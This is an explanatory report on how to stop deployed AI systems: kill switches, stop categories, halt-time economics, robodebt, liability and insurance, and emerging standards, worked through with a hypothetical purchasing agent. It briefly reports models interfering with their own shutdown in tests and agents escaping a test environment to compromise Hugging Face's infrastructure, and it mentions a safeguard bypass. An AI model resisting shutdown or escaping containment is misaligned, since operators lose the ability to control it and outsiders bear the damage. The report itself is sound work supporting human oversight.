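# Stop Conditions and Intervention Protocols for Deployed AI Systems

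## What it means to stop a deployed AI system

A stop condition is a stated observation or event that requires a person or mechanism to intervene in a running AI system. Intervening means deliberately changing the system while it runs to end or limit harm. Interventions range from slowing the system down to shutting it off, and an operator's ranking of several interventions by severity is a graded response. An intervention protocol specifies who acts, on what part of the system, in what order, and what they record.

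In public debate, people usually call this a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a means for an organisation to quickly shut down any process it believes is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants already have such systems. The term is a little misleading for AI because it suggests a single switch, while a deployed AI system has several parts with several owners.

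### The purchasing agent

An imaginary company uses an AI agent for its routine buying. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, over several steps, with little human involvement. This one tracks stock levels, compares suppliers' prices and places 40 orders a minute.

The system is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model runs on the computers of the firm that developed it, called the provider. The company that uses the system in its own operations, called the deployer, reaches the model over the internet.

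The model can request a purchase by producing a line of text, such as a request for 200 air filters from a certain supplier, but it cannot buy anything itself. Ordinary software called the controlling program, which runs on a cloud server that the company rents, reads the line and places the order. This program holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys for the company's payment account and the suppliers' ordering sites. It also connects the model to its tools, the outside services through which the system acts. In practice, several programs usually share this work.

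*The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, emphasizes this division between the model and the program that carries out its requests. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and the email goes out only if a program with access to the account sends it. Whether anyone can halt the system therefore depends heavily on what the program is allowed to do and who controls its permissions. The program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. Models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. The model may not follow an instruction to stop buying, for example, but revoking the purchasing agent's payment key works regardless of what the model writes next.

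### Why "turn it off" is ambiguous

Suppose that at 10:00 the agent starts ordering ten times what the company needs. At 10:05, after 200 orders have gone out, a buyer notices and tells a colleague to turn it off.

The provider could block the company's access to the model. The model would then request no new orders, but the controlling program might keep processing those already in its queue. An engineer could instead shut down the server, which would halt the queue but might also make the only list of the agent's purchases inaccessible. If the server restarts automatically, the program would resume with its access keys intact. The finance department could cancel the payment credentials, which would stop payments made with them, but suppliers who ship on credit would continue to fill orders.

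None of these measures recalls the 200 orders, which sit in the suppliers' systems and look like any other order. Perez writes more generally that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop has to close each one.

The halt time runs from the first harmful act until the system has verifiably stopped. If finance needs until 10:08 to cancel the keys, the halt time is eight minutes and the damage is up to 320 orders. The safe state is the defined condition in which a stopped system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done. For the purchasing agent, a reasonable safe state would be no working payment key, an empty queue, a complete list of open orders and a named buyer dealing with them. That buyer is also the fallback, the person or system that takes over the stopped system's work.

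A drafter must also name the stop site, the place where someone applies the halt. It can be anywhere from the model and its tools down to the chips and the power supply. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party with technical control at a given level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

### Stopping and overseeing

Much writing on AI safety assumes that a person will supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Perez treats stopping as a separate subject from this oversight. Oversight is continuous, whereas a stop is used only after the usual protections have failed. A stop can also happen without human involvement. Certified flight-control systems, for example, already override pilots in some conditions.

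The purchasing agent places 40 orders a minute, so a person approving each one has a second and a half to do it. Research that Perez reviews shows that people tend to defer to an automated system even when it is wrong, and that they become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they lend legitimacy to those algorithms through a check that humans cannot perform. A rule that disables the payment key when orders pass a set rate works even if no one is paying attention.

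Perez goes further and calls oversight the wrong starting point for a law of stop, which seems slightly too strong. An automatic rule catches only the harms its author thought of, and the first sign of trouble may be a supplier calling to question an order for 4,000 air filters. Someone has to take that call and be able to act on it.

### Four questions for any stop

Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a system must answer four questions. What can be stopped, at which site, how fast, and with what collateral harm? Who may stop it, under what conditions, and over whose objection? What evidence justifies the stop? Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm, or contest a stop?

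Evidence and knowledge are easy to confuse. The supplier on the telephone has excellent evidence, but if the company's protocol accepts alerts only from its own monitoring software, the supplier's knowledge cannot trigger the protocol.

A real case shows how widely the answers can differ. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had the technical means to stop the models but could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. According to Perez, the parties disagreed about nearly everything else: who should have the authority to halt such a service, whether a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards was reason enough, and who should have the final say on safety. The models returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated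 bypass.

### The escalator, the plant and the railway

Engineers and regulators answered these questions for other machines long ago. Perez's first example is the red button beside an escalator. The hazard is in plain view, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it usually makes riders safer.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), numbered ISO 13850, sets the general rules for emergency stop buttons. A single human action must start the stop. The function must be available at all times, override every other operation and hold until someone resets it by hand. Designers must also work through the consequences beforehand, so that a person deciding whether to press the button need not consider them. This is perhaps the most useful idea an AI deployer can borrow. A warehouse clerk who finds unwanted filters arriving should be able to halt the purchasing agent without first working out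 what happens to part-paid invoices. Under the standard, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and never replaces them, so the purchasing agent still needs a spending limit.

Even this simple device can fail in two ways. A missed stop occurs when a system needs to be halted and isn't. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. After a publicity campaign about the buttons, the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. The two incidents suggest that a button helps only people who think of using it, though they don't prove that the campaign worked. A false stop is a halt that wasn't needed, and on an escalator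 it can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

Stopping a chemical plant is itself dangerous because the process holds material hot, under pressure or in mid-reaction, and an abrupt power cut can cause the very release the operators wanted to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a fixed sequence. The last automatic layer before relief valves and physical containment is a safety instrumented system. The first edition of the governing standard, IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003), described such a system as a combination of sensors, a logic solver that determines the response, and final elements, such as valves, that carry it out. A rough equivalent for the purchasing agent could be a counter of orders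 per minute, a fixed rule that compares the count with a limit, and a switch that disables the payment key, all outside the model's reach.

IEC attached two remarks to its definition of a safe state that also apply well to AI systems. A process may have to pass through intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and some safe states last only as long as someone keeps controlling the process. A factory that needs fresh parts every day cannot go long without ordering anything, so "no purchases" is safe only while a buyer orders the essentials by hand.

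Industrial plants also show how a well-designed stop can fail. At DuPont's La Porte site in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded, but staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar condensate problem, and a toxic release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. The malware was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A stop mechanism that runs on software needs its own protection, especially if the system it is meant to halt can write code.

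IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the later edition of the plant standard, sets requirements for the whole chain from sensor to final element. It leaves open Perez's question of who must carry them out, which depends on project planning and national regulation.

On a railway, one stopped train can stop others. Near Lewisham in London, on 2 March 2018, ice on the electric rail left one train struggling to move. Signalling staff had sent the next train up directly behind it, and that train stood across a junction for over an hour. The train behind that one blocked another junction, which left seven more unable to move. Passengers began climbing down onto the track, some of them possibly while the rail was still live. This delayed the return of power, and trains stood for about four and a half hours. Nobody had used an emergency stop, so the case is more relevant to the consequences of a halt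 than to the decision to order one. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), an existing emergency rule would have let the held train pass the signal and enter the platform, but staff decided too late to use it.

A purchasing agent is part of such a network. The company's production schedule depends on its orders, and so do suppliers, some of whom may run agents of their own. Whoever halts the agent needs to give early notice to the people who depend on it.

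Railways also needed a rule for missing signals. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez consulted, a driver whose train set off a warning charge on the rail had to stop and, if no further signal came, treat its absence as a danger signal. A deployer could similarly make stopping the agent the default when monitoring fails.

### Three ways to remove power

The most precise vocabulary for stopping comes from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Its European text, IEC's *BS EN 60204-1* (2018), defines three stop categories, which differ in when the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) lose power. Robot makers use these categories; Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists all three for its machines. IEC wrote them for physical machinery, so the right-hand column below is an analogy and not part of the standard.

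| Stop category | On a machine | On the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes at once; the stop is uncontrolled | Revoke the payment key and every supplier login immediately; half-finished orders stay half finished |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, then loses power | Accept no new orders, clear the queue, cancel what suppliers will still cancel, list the rest, then revoke the keys |
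| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Cease ordering but keep the keys and logins active |

IEC notes that it can be enough to remove the power needed to produce force, for instance by disengaging a clutch while the motor turns. Revoking the purchasing agent's credentials works the same way, because the model can still produce text but cannot buy anything. Switching off only the model leaves the credentials active, so purchases already in the queue could still be charged to the bank account.

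An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or category 1, chosen through a risk assessment. If the purchasing agent is paying a fraudster, category 0 is right because every second of access costs money. If it is over-ordering from honest suppliers, category 1 may do less damage because the logins that place orders are also needed to cancel them. The controlling program must then carry out the wind-down from a fixed script, since a wind-down run by the model would depend on the part that has just gone wrong. A category 2 stop suits a pause while someone checks a price, but in an emergency it would leave a misbehaving system with a working payment key. The IEC allows power to stay on after an emergency stop only where cutting it would create further risks. Even then, something must monitor the stopped machine and cut the power if it fails to stay stopped.

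Under the same standard, resetting an emergency stop may permit a restart but must never cause one. Many cloud servers, however, automatically relaunch a program that crashes. If a company halted its purchasing agent by killing the controlling program on such a server, the agent could be placing orders again within a minute.

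## Who bears the cost when there is no common standard

When the purchasing agent orders ten times what its company needs, the company pays for only part of the damage. A supplier may already have cut steel for parts that nobody else will buy, and its other customers wait longer for their orders. This harm is an externalised cost, because it results from an operator's decision but falls on people the operator does not compensate. The operator usually decides when to halt the system, but has little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on others.

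### A rule for when to stop

Suppose a halt costs C and prevents a harm L that would otherwise occur with probability p. The expected harm is pL, so stopping is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L. An operator who bears only a share a of the harm compares C with apL, and so waits until p exceeds C/(aL).

Suppose halting the purchasing agent costs $50,000 in delayed production and staff time, and the harm at stake is $2 million. If the company counted everyone's losses, it would halt once the probability of harm passed 2.5%. If it bears a tenth of the harm and counts only that $200,000, the threshold rises to 25%.

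At a probability of 20%, the expected harm is $400,000, eight times the cost of the halt. The company's share of that is $40,000, less than the halt would cost, so it correctly calculates that it would save money by leaving the agent running.

| Share of the harm the operator bears | Operator's own exposure | Probability above which stopping pays the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000,000 | 2.5% |
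| 50% | $1,000,000 | 5% |
| 10% | $200,000 | 25% |
| 2.5% | $50,000 | 100% |

With a share below 2.5%, the operator loses money by stopping even when the harm is certain.

The rule omits several complications. L should include only harm that a halt can still prevent, so it excludes the 200 orders already sent. The operator usually estimates p and has an interest in a low figure. Some losses that look external also affect the operator, as when a supplier refuses further business, and the operator's share should include them.

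### What missing standards add

Courts can raise the operator's share of the harm by making the operator compensate victims, but only if the victims can prove their case. Suppose the operator bears 10% of the harm directly and victims recover the other 90% with probability q. The operator's expected share is then 0.1 + 0.9q. The threshold returns to 2.5% if victims always win and is about 9% if they win one time in five.

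When an agent causes harm, it is difficult to prove how the harm came about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case much like the purchasing agent's, in which an order affects a vendor, a rival and perhaps workers' safety, though none of these parties agreed to let the agent buy anything. The causes of a bad order may include the vendor's web page, the search step that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to order and the review schedule that let the mistake recur. Any liability rule therefore requires a record that links each decision to the resulting action. It must also be possible to match one party's records with another's. If the provider logs only text and the deployer logs only payments, with no shared order number or clock, a supplier with both logs may still be unable to show what happened.

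A supplier who complains that the company stopped too late must also show when it should have stopped. Without a common threshold, the company can call its own limit reasonable, and the supplier has no accepted figure to dispute it with.

Insurers and customers also cannot charge slow operators more if each operator measures speed differently. The purchasing agent's halt time would be three minutes instead of eight if the company started the clock only when the buyer noticed.

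Competition makes this worse because a company with a 2.5% threshold for halting pays for many stops that a rival with a 25% threshold avoids, and its prices have to cover them. A shared limit would impose the same expense on both.

### Safety and environmental costs

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. About 700 of its agents escaped the test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The work of detecting and stopping the intrusion therefore fell to an outsider, which could not ask the operator for a shutdown because it did not know who the operator was.

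It is even harder to hold anyone responsible for environmental harm. An agent that repeats a failed task all weekend wastes electricity and cooling water. Its operator pays the bill, but the price may not cover emissions or the strain on local water supplies. The operator bears almost none of this unpriced harm. Millions of people share it, and each run adds so little that no single victim has a claim worth bringing.

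### Robodebt

The best-documented social case is the automated process, later known as robodebt, that Australia's federal government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The process used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but the question of who should have stopped it, and at whose expense, applies equally to AI systems.

The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and then honestly claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the person could explain the discrepancy, the government declared a debt and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

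According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

In late 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials still told Cabinet that no new legislation was necessary, and projected that a package with robodebt as its main measure would save A$1.7 billion over five years. By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Justice Jonathan Beach,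 who approved the 2026 settlement, considered it clear by 2017 at the latest that the scheme was unlawful, but it ran for another two and a half years.

The stopping rule helps to explain the delay. Halting meant giving up the projected savings, so C looked enormous to the government. But part of those savings was money taken from people who did not owe it, and giving that up costs society nothing. The government also underestimated the harm of continuing, most of which fell on welfare recipients.

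The government eventually paid more than the refunds, adding A$112 million in a first settlement in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million in a second. The second settlement includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The same report puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to combine the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government was never owed. The administrator expects to make the last individually assessed payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

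The gap between the two settlements shows how much compensation can depend on records. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge thought the negligence claims weak and found little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and harmed people. The second settlement, which also covers some bereaved relatives, is nearly five times as large as the first. The case might never have reached court if a law firm had not taken it without a guaranteed fee.

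Australia had institutions that might have intervened in robodebt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's prudential regulator, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies did not hinder the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear route to review and published algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit them. It also recommended that staff pause recovery of any disputed debt where the law allows, which is a stop condition for a single debt. Robodebt had no number of disputes or tribunal defeats at which the whole system should halt, and the recommendations on automation did not set one.

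### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents, recording what stopped each system or, if nothing did, what could have. Perez settled their disagreements using rules set in advance and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%.

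A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product afterwards did not qualify. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, 58 were orders from governments or agencies, 41 were court orders, 34 were cut-offs by platforms or infrastructure providers, and 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system itself. Some of these counts may be generous. For example, Perez counts robodebt as a court-ordered stop because of a ruling that set aside one woman's debt, though the government had already abandoned the method by then.

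In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have halted the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the authority or the means was missing. Perez classed the gap as legal when a means of stopping the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use, and as technical when someone would first have had to build the means.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal gap | Technical gap |
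|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| *By autonomy* | | |
| Non-agentic tools | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |
| *By harm* | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Perez's typical example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution existed to suspend it. A system can easily stay in use despite criticism when those with power over it are not the people it harms. The study did not record who bore the consequences of each incident or why operators carried on, so its findings are consistent with the argument about externalised costs but do not test it.

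The reversal for agentic systems matters to anyone writing a stop condition for one, but the numbers are small. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Six is too few to conclude much about a system like the purchasing agent, whose company can already revoke its payment key.

The 80% figure also isn't an estimate for AI systems in general, because the database holds publicly reported incidents and people rarely report a harm that somebody quietly prevented. The coding is also uneven. Before Perez intervened, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Autonomy was the least reliable category. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed, and five needed correcting.

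The weakest finding is probably the large majority of legal gaps. The coding rules counted harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because victims chiefly lacked a remedy that works across borders and anyone with a legal duty to them. But the same rules acknowledged that no one can yet screen such content reliably, which is clearly a technical gap. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 legal cases as technical would make the two categories equal, and informational harms alone account for 236 of the 506. Perez concedes that the result depends heavily on this choice.

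### Liability and insurance as alternatives

Some economists would say that a standard is unnecessary. If the law made operators pay for all the harm they cause, each would bear the full $2 million and choose the 2.5% threshold on its own. Each operator would also know its cost of halting far better than a committee could.

The argument holds only up to the amount a company can pay. A company with $500,000 in assets can be made to pay at most that much, so its threshold is 10% however good the courts are. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance can help, since the insurer has the money and can charge risky clients more, but an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard.

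Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when the benefit of insurance outweighs the hazard. Insurers have sometimes audited their clients, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risk to win business, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes whose victims are not the company's customers, because market pressure is weakest there. For the most advanced AI developers, Trout expects this to happen only if governments require insurance against catastrophic risks, encourage a specialised insurer and stop developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, although the finding that the market will fall short by itself does little to promote that business.

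At present, many insurers are moving away from AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that a growing number were asking American state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions. The broadest removes generative AI from a business's general liability cover for injury and property damage. If the purchasing agent bought the wrong dust filter and a worker fell ill, that exclusion might leave the claim uninsured. By September it was already on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. (This ISO is the Insurance Services Office, an American firm that drafts policy wording, and has no connection with the standards body.)

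Many other policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported concern that the omission would lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if broad exclusions spread (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

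An exclusion's one merit is that a company able to pay has more reason to halt in time, because it must cover the whole loss itself. If the company cannot pay, the sick worker gets nothing.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes how courts should assign blame when agents cause harm, treats such cover as useful but warns of moral hazard unless liability depends on whether someone has verified the limits placed on the system. To check those limits or compare halt times between clients, an insurer would need common records and measures, which operators now lack. Insurers could write a private standard for these themselves, as they have written safety codes in other industries.

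### Standards that make matters worse

Halting a system can also harm people, and the person who orders the halt may not be one of them. If that person bears a share b of the cost of halting, the threshold becomes bC/(aL). A manager who takes all the blame for a bad purchase but bears only a tenth of the cost of an idle factory will halt the purchasing agent at a probability of 0.25%, a tenth of the level that would justify halting. A standard that penalised missed stops but not false ones would give every operator the same incentive to halt too early.

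The US government ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but customers bore much of the cost, including a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who relied on the less restricted model. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic maintained that the bypass at issue was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. People can still reasonably disagree about whether the halt was necessary, partly because there was no agreed threshold to judge it by.

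A premature standard could also entrench a bad practice. The right threshold depends on C/L, the cost of halting divided by the loss at stake, which varies widely. A hospital that would lose $1 million by halting its scheduling system, with the same $2 million at stake, should wait until the probability of harm reaches 50%, so a uniform threshold of 2.5% would shut the system down far too often. Rules also tend to stay in force after the knowledge behind them is outdated, because companies build their systems and audits around them. The human-oversight policies that Ben Green examined illustrate the danger of standardizing a bad practice, because they require a check that people cannot perform.

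The risk is mostly in the future, because only seven of the forty AI-governance instruments Perez surveyed contain any binding stop requirement. Standards bodies could first settle what operators measure and record, such as when to start timing a halt and what counts as a false stop. They could leave trigger levels to each operator, provided it publishes and justifies them. The company could still choose a trigger level of 25%, but a supplier who read that figure could demand payment in advance.

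## What a stop specification contains and what standards supply

A published trigger level is of little use on its own. If the company has not decided who may revoke the payment key, the agent keeps ordering while staff look for someone with access. A complete stop specification therefore has ten elements, illustrated here for the purchasing agent with invented figures.

| Element | For the purchasing agent |
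|---|---|
| Scope | The controlling program, its link to the model, the payment key and all supplier logins, but not the stock database that other systems share |
| Stop conditions | Orders for an item pass three times its normal weekly use, a supplier questions an order, or monitoring goes silent for a minute |
| Graded responses | Cut the rate to five orders a minute, block one supplier, suspend all ordering, return to the previous version, or shut down |
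| Stop sites | The payment account, the suppliers' ordering sites, the rented server and the provider's model service |
| Order of steps | For over-ordering: accept no new orders, clear the queue, cancel open orders, revoke the keys. For fraud: revoke the keys first |
| Safe state and fallback | No working payment key, an empty queue and a full list of open orders, with a named buyer ordering essentials by hand |
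| Authority and authentication | Any employee may suspend ordering; only the duty manager may shut the agent down, using a personal security key |
| Records | Every order, alert and intervention, with shared order numbers and one clock, in storage the agent cannot alter |
| Tests and metrics | A quarterly drill with dummy orders, a halt time under two minutes, and counts of false and missed stops |
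| Restart conditions | Engineers have fixed the cause and tested the fix, and the heads of purchasing and finance both approve |

The entries also have to fit together. If the order counter reports only once an hour, up to 2,400 orders can go out before anything compares the count with the limit, so a two-minute halt time is impossible. If the named buyer works only on weekdays, a stop on Saturday has no fallback.

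In the survey of forty AI-governance instruments, Perez found none that fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Technical standards fill some of these gaps. Nearly all are voluntary, so a company has to follow them only if a law, a customer or an insurer requires it.

### States, control points and handovers

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) contains the most careful vocabulary for controlling an AI system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC issued it as a technical specification, which represents less settled agreement than a full international standard, and they intend it mainly as guidance.

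ISO and IEC define controllability as the property that lets a controller (an authorised person or another external agent) intervene in an AI system's functioning. The system must present its state in a way that allows the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The purchasing agent meets the first condition if staff can see its queue, order rate and active logins. It meets the second if it reliably suspends ordering when instructed to.

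Under the same specification, a controllable AI system consists of two systems, one that does the AI work and a separate one that controls it. This rules out a design in which the purchasing agent's model decides whether it has ordered too much.

Designers should divide the system's operation into distinct states. For the purchasing agent, these might be ordering, paused, winding down and stopped. Each state should mean something to the business and last long enough for someone to test it. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should lead into it. Typing "please finish up" to the model would not count as a defined operation for starting a wind-down.

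A safe state, in this vocabulary, neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state, which supports the Metropolitan Railway's rule of stopping when a signal is missing. But the definition is too strict if taken literally. Halting the purchasing agent will almost always delay something, so the agent might have no safe state. A drafter should instead list the consequences the company will accept and how long it will accept them.

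ISO and IEC also name an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. A broken connection or what they call "system defection" can cause it. A specification needs at least one stop site that still works in this state. For the purchasing agent, that could be the bank, which can refuse payments even if the controlling program does not respond to any commands.

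The account of handovers is probably the most useful part. A control point is a place where a controller can act on the system, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The new controller doesn't have to use them immediately, so a buyer can take over the supplier logins without yet cancelling anything. Nobody orders the essentials if the agent stops before the buyer takes over, and both may order the same filters if the buyer starts while the agent's logins still work.

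The specification also defines a cost of control, which includes the time, energy and materials spent as well as effects outside the system, such as a supplier's loss on a cancelled order.

TS 8200 has chapters on testing controllability, with sample reports, but it deliberately does not settle who should be in charge. Its contents list has no clause on restarting after a stop. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy, which a supplier would have to pay to check a company's claim to follow it.

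### Plans for failure and deactivation

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management standard, so it deals more with how an organisation runs its AI work than with the AI system itself. Auditors can certify organisations against it. Its guidance on technical documentation, in Annex B.6.2.7, recommends a documented plan for managing failures, which might cover rolling the system back, turning off features and notifying customers. It also recommends documenting which events staff should monitor.

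A certified company therefore has a natural place to keep its stop plan. But the certificate covers the company's management system, and it does not show that anyone has tried revoking the payment key. The guidance also does not specify which response to use for each failure.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, goes further. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* reproduces the item with its supporting guidance, which recommends that an organisation:

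- set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating the system;
- plan backup systems and trace the effects of a stop on whatever depends on it;
- preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review;
- investigate the root cause, and set criteria for putting corrected components back into use.

This covers more of the ten elements than most alternatives do, but it doesn't specify values. A company could truthfully report that it had a threshold even if that threshold were a million orders a minute.

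The reference to intended use is also a weakness. Robodebt did what its designers intended, so a reviewer who checked it only against its purpose would have found little wrong. The supporting guidance is better because it also gives grounds for deactivation when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or when no feasible fix would meet legal requirements. Stop conditions based on MANAGE 2.4 should include those grounds.

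A standard for comparing systems would help insurers and customers. The engineering association IEEE (2024) published a candidate, IEEE 7009, in July 2024, seven years after authorising the project. It covers fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, describes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a poor result. IEEE authorised a follow-on project in November 2024.

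Failing safely is only part of stopping, because an agent can go wrong without any technical fault. It might order ten times too many filters while every program runs and every order goes through. A mechanism triggered by component failure would not respond, so the company would need a separate rule about quantities.

### The European draft on human oversight

The European work could acquire more legal force than any of these documents. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, as the Commission's research centre, the JRC, explains. Authorities assume that the company meets the legal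 requirements the standard covers. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a company that chooses another method has to prove that it is good enough.

The standard on human oversight has not reached that stage, and its text can still change. The draft, prEN 18229-3, has a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public enquiry ending on 7 October, according to the German standards body's record (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A single draft previously covered oversight, logging and transparency, according to Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025). Logging now has a separate draft, *prEN 18229-1* (iTeh Standards). AESIA has issued its own oversight guideline for use until the European standards are ready.

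DIN has published the draft's contents list, which includes two clauses on speed. One covers the time available for a reaction, and the other covers cases, such as the purchasing agent, in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also has clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

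The person in charge must be able to disregard an output, override it, reverse it, and move the system to a safe state. If the purchasing agent only suggested orders, a buyer could disregard a suggestion for 4,000 filters, or override it and order 400. Once the agent places orders itself, disregarding an output achieves nothing because the order has already been sent, and the buyer can reverse it only if the supplier agrees to cancel. For a fast agent, the ability to move it to a safe state matters most.

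The contents list of BSI's draft *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* has no heading for restart conditions, the sequence of a shutdown, or places outside the system where it can be stopped. The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a company that only runs a supplier's agent may have to rely on the draft's clauses about measures that deployers carry out. The EU's AI Act requires oversight only for high-risk systems, so its requirements probably wouldn't cover an ordinary AI purchasing agent.

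The quality management standard EN 18286 shows how the remaining steps work. It is the first published standard to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it requires providers to maintain a management system, as ISO/IEC 42001 does in general. The public enquiry on EN 18286 began in late 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as starting on 14 October. At that pace, the oversight standard would take effect around the summer of 2027. In *AI Act* (2025), European Parliament Research expects the amended law to apply in full in 2028, which leaves some room for delay.

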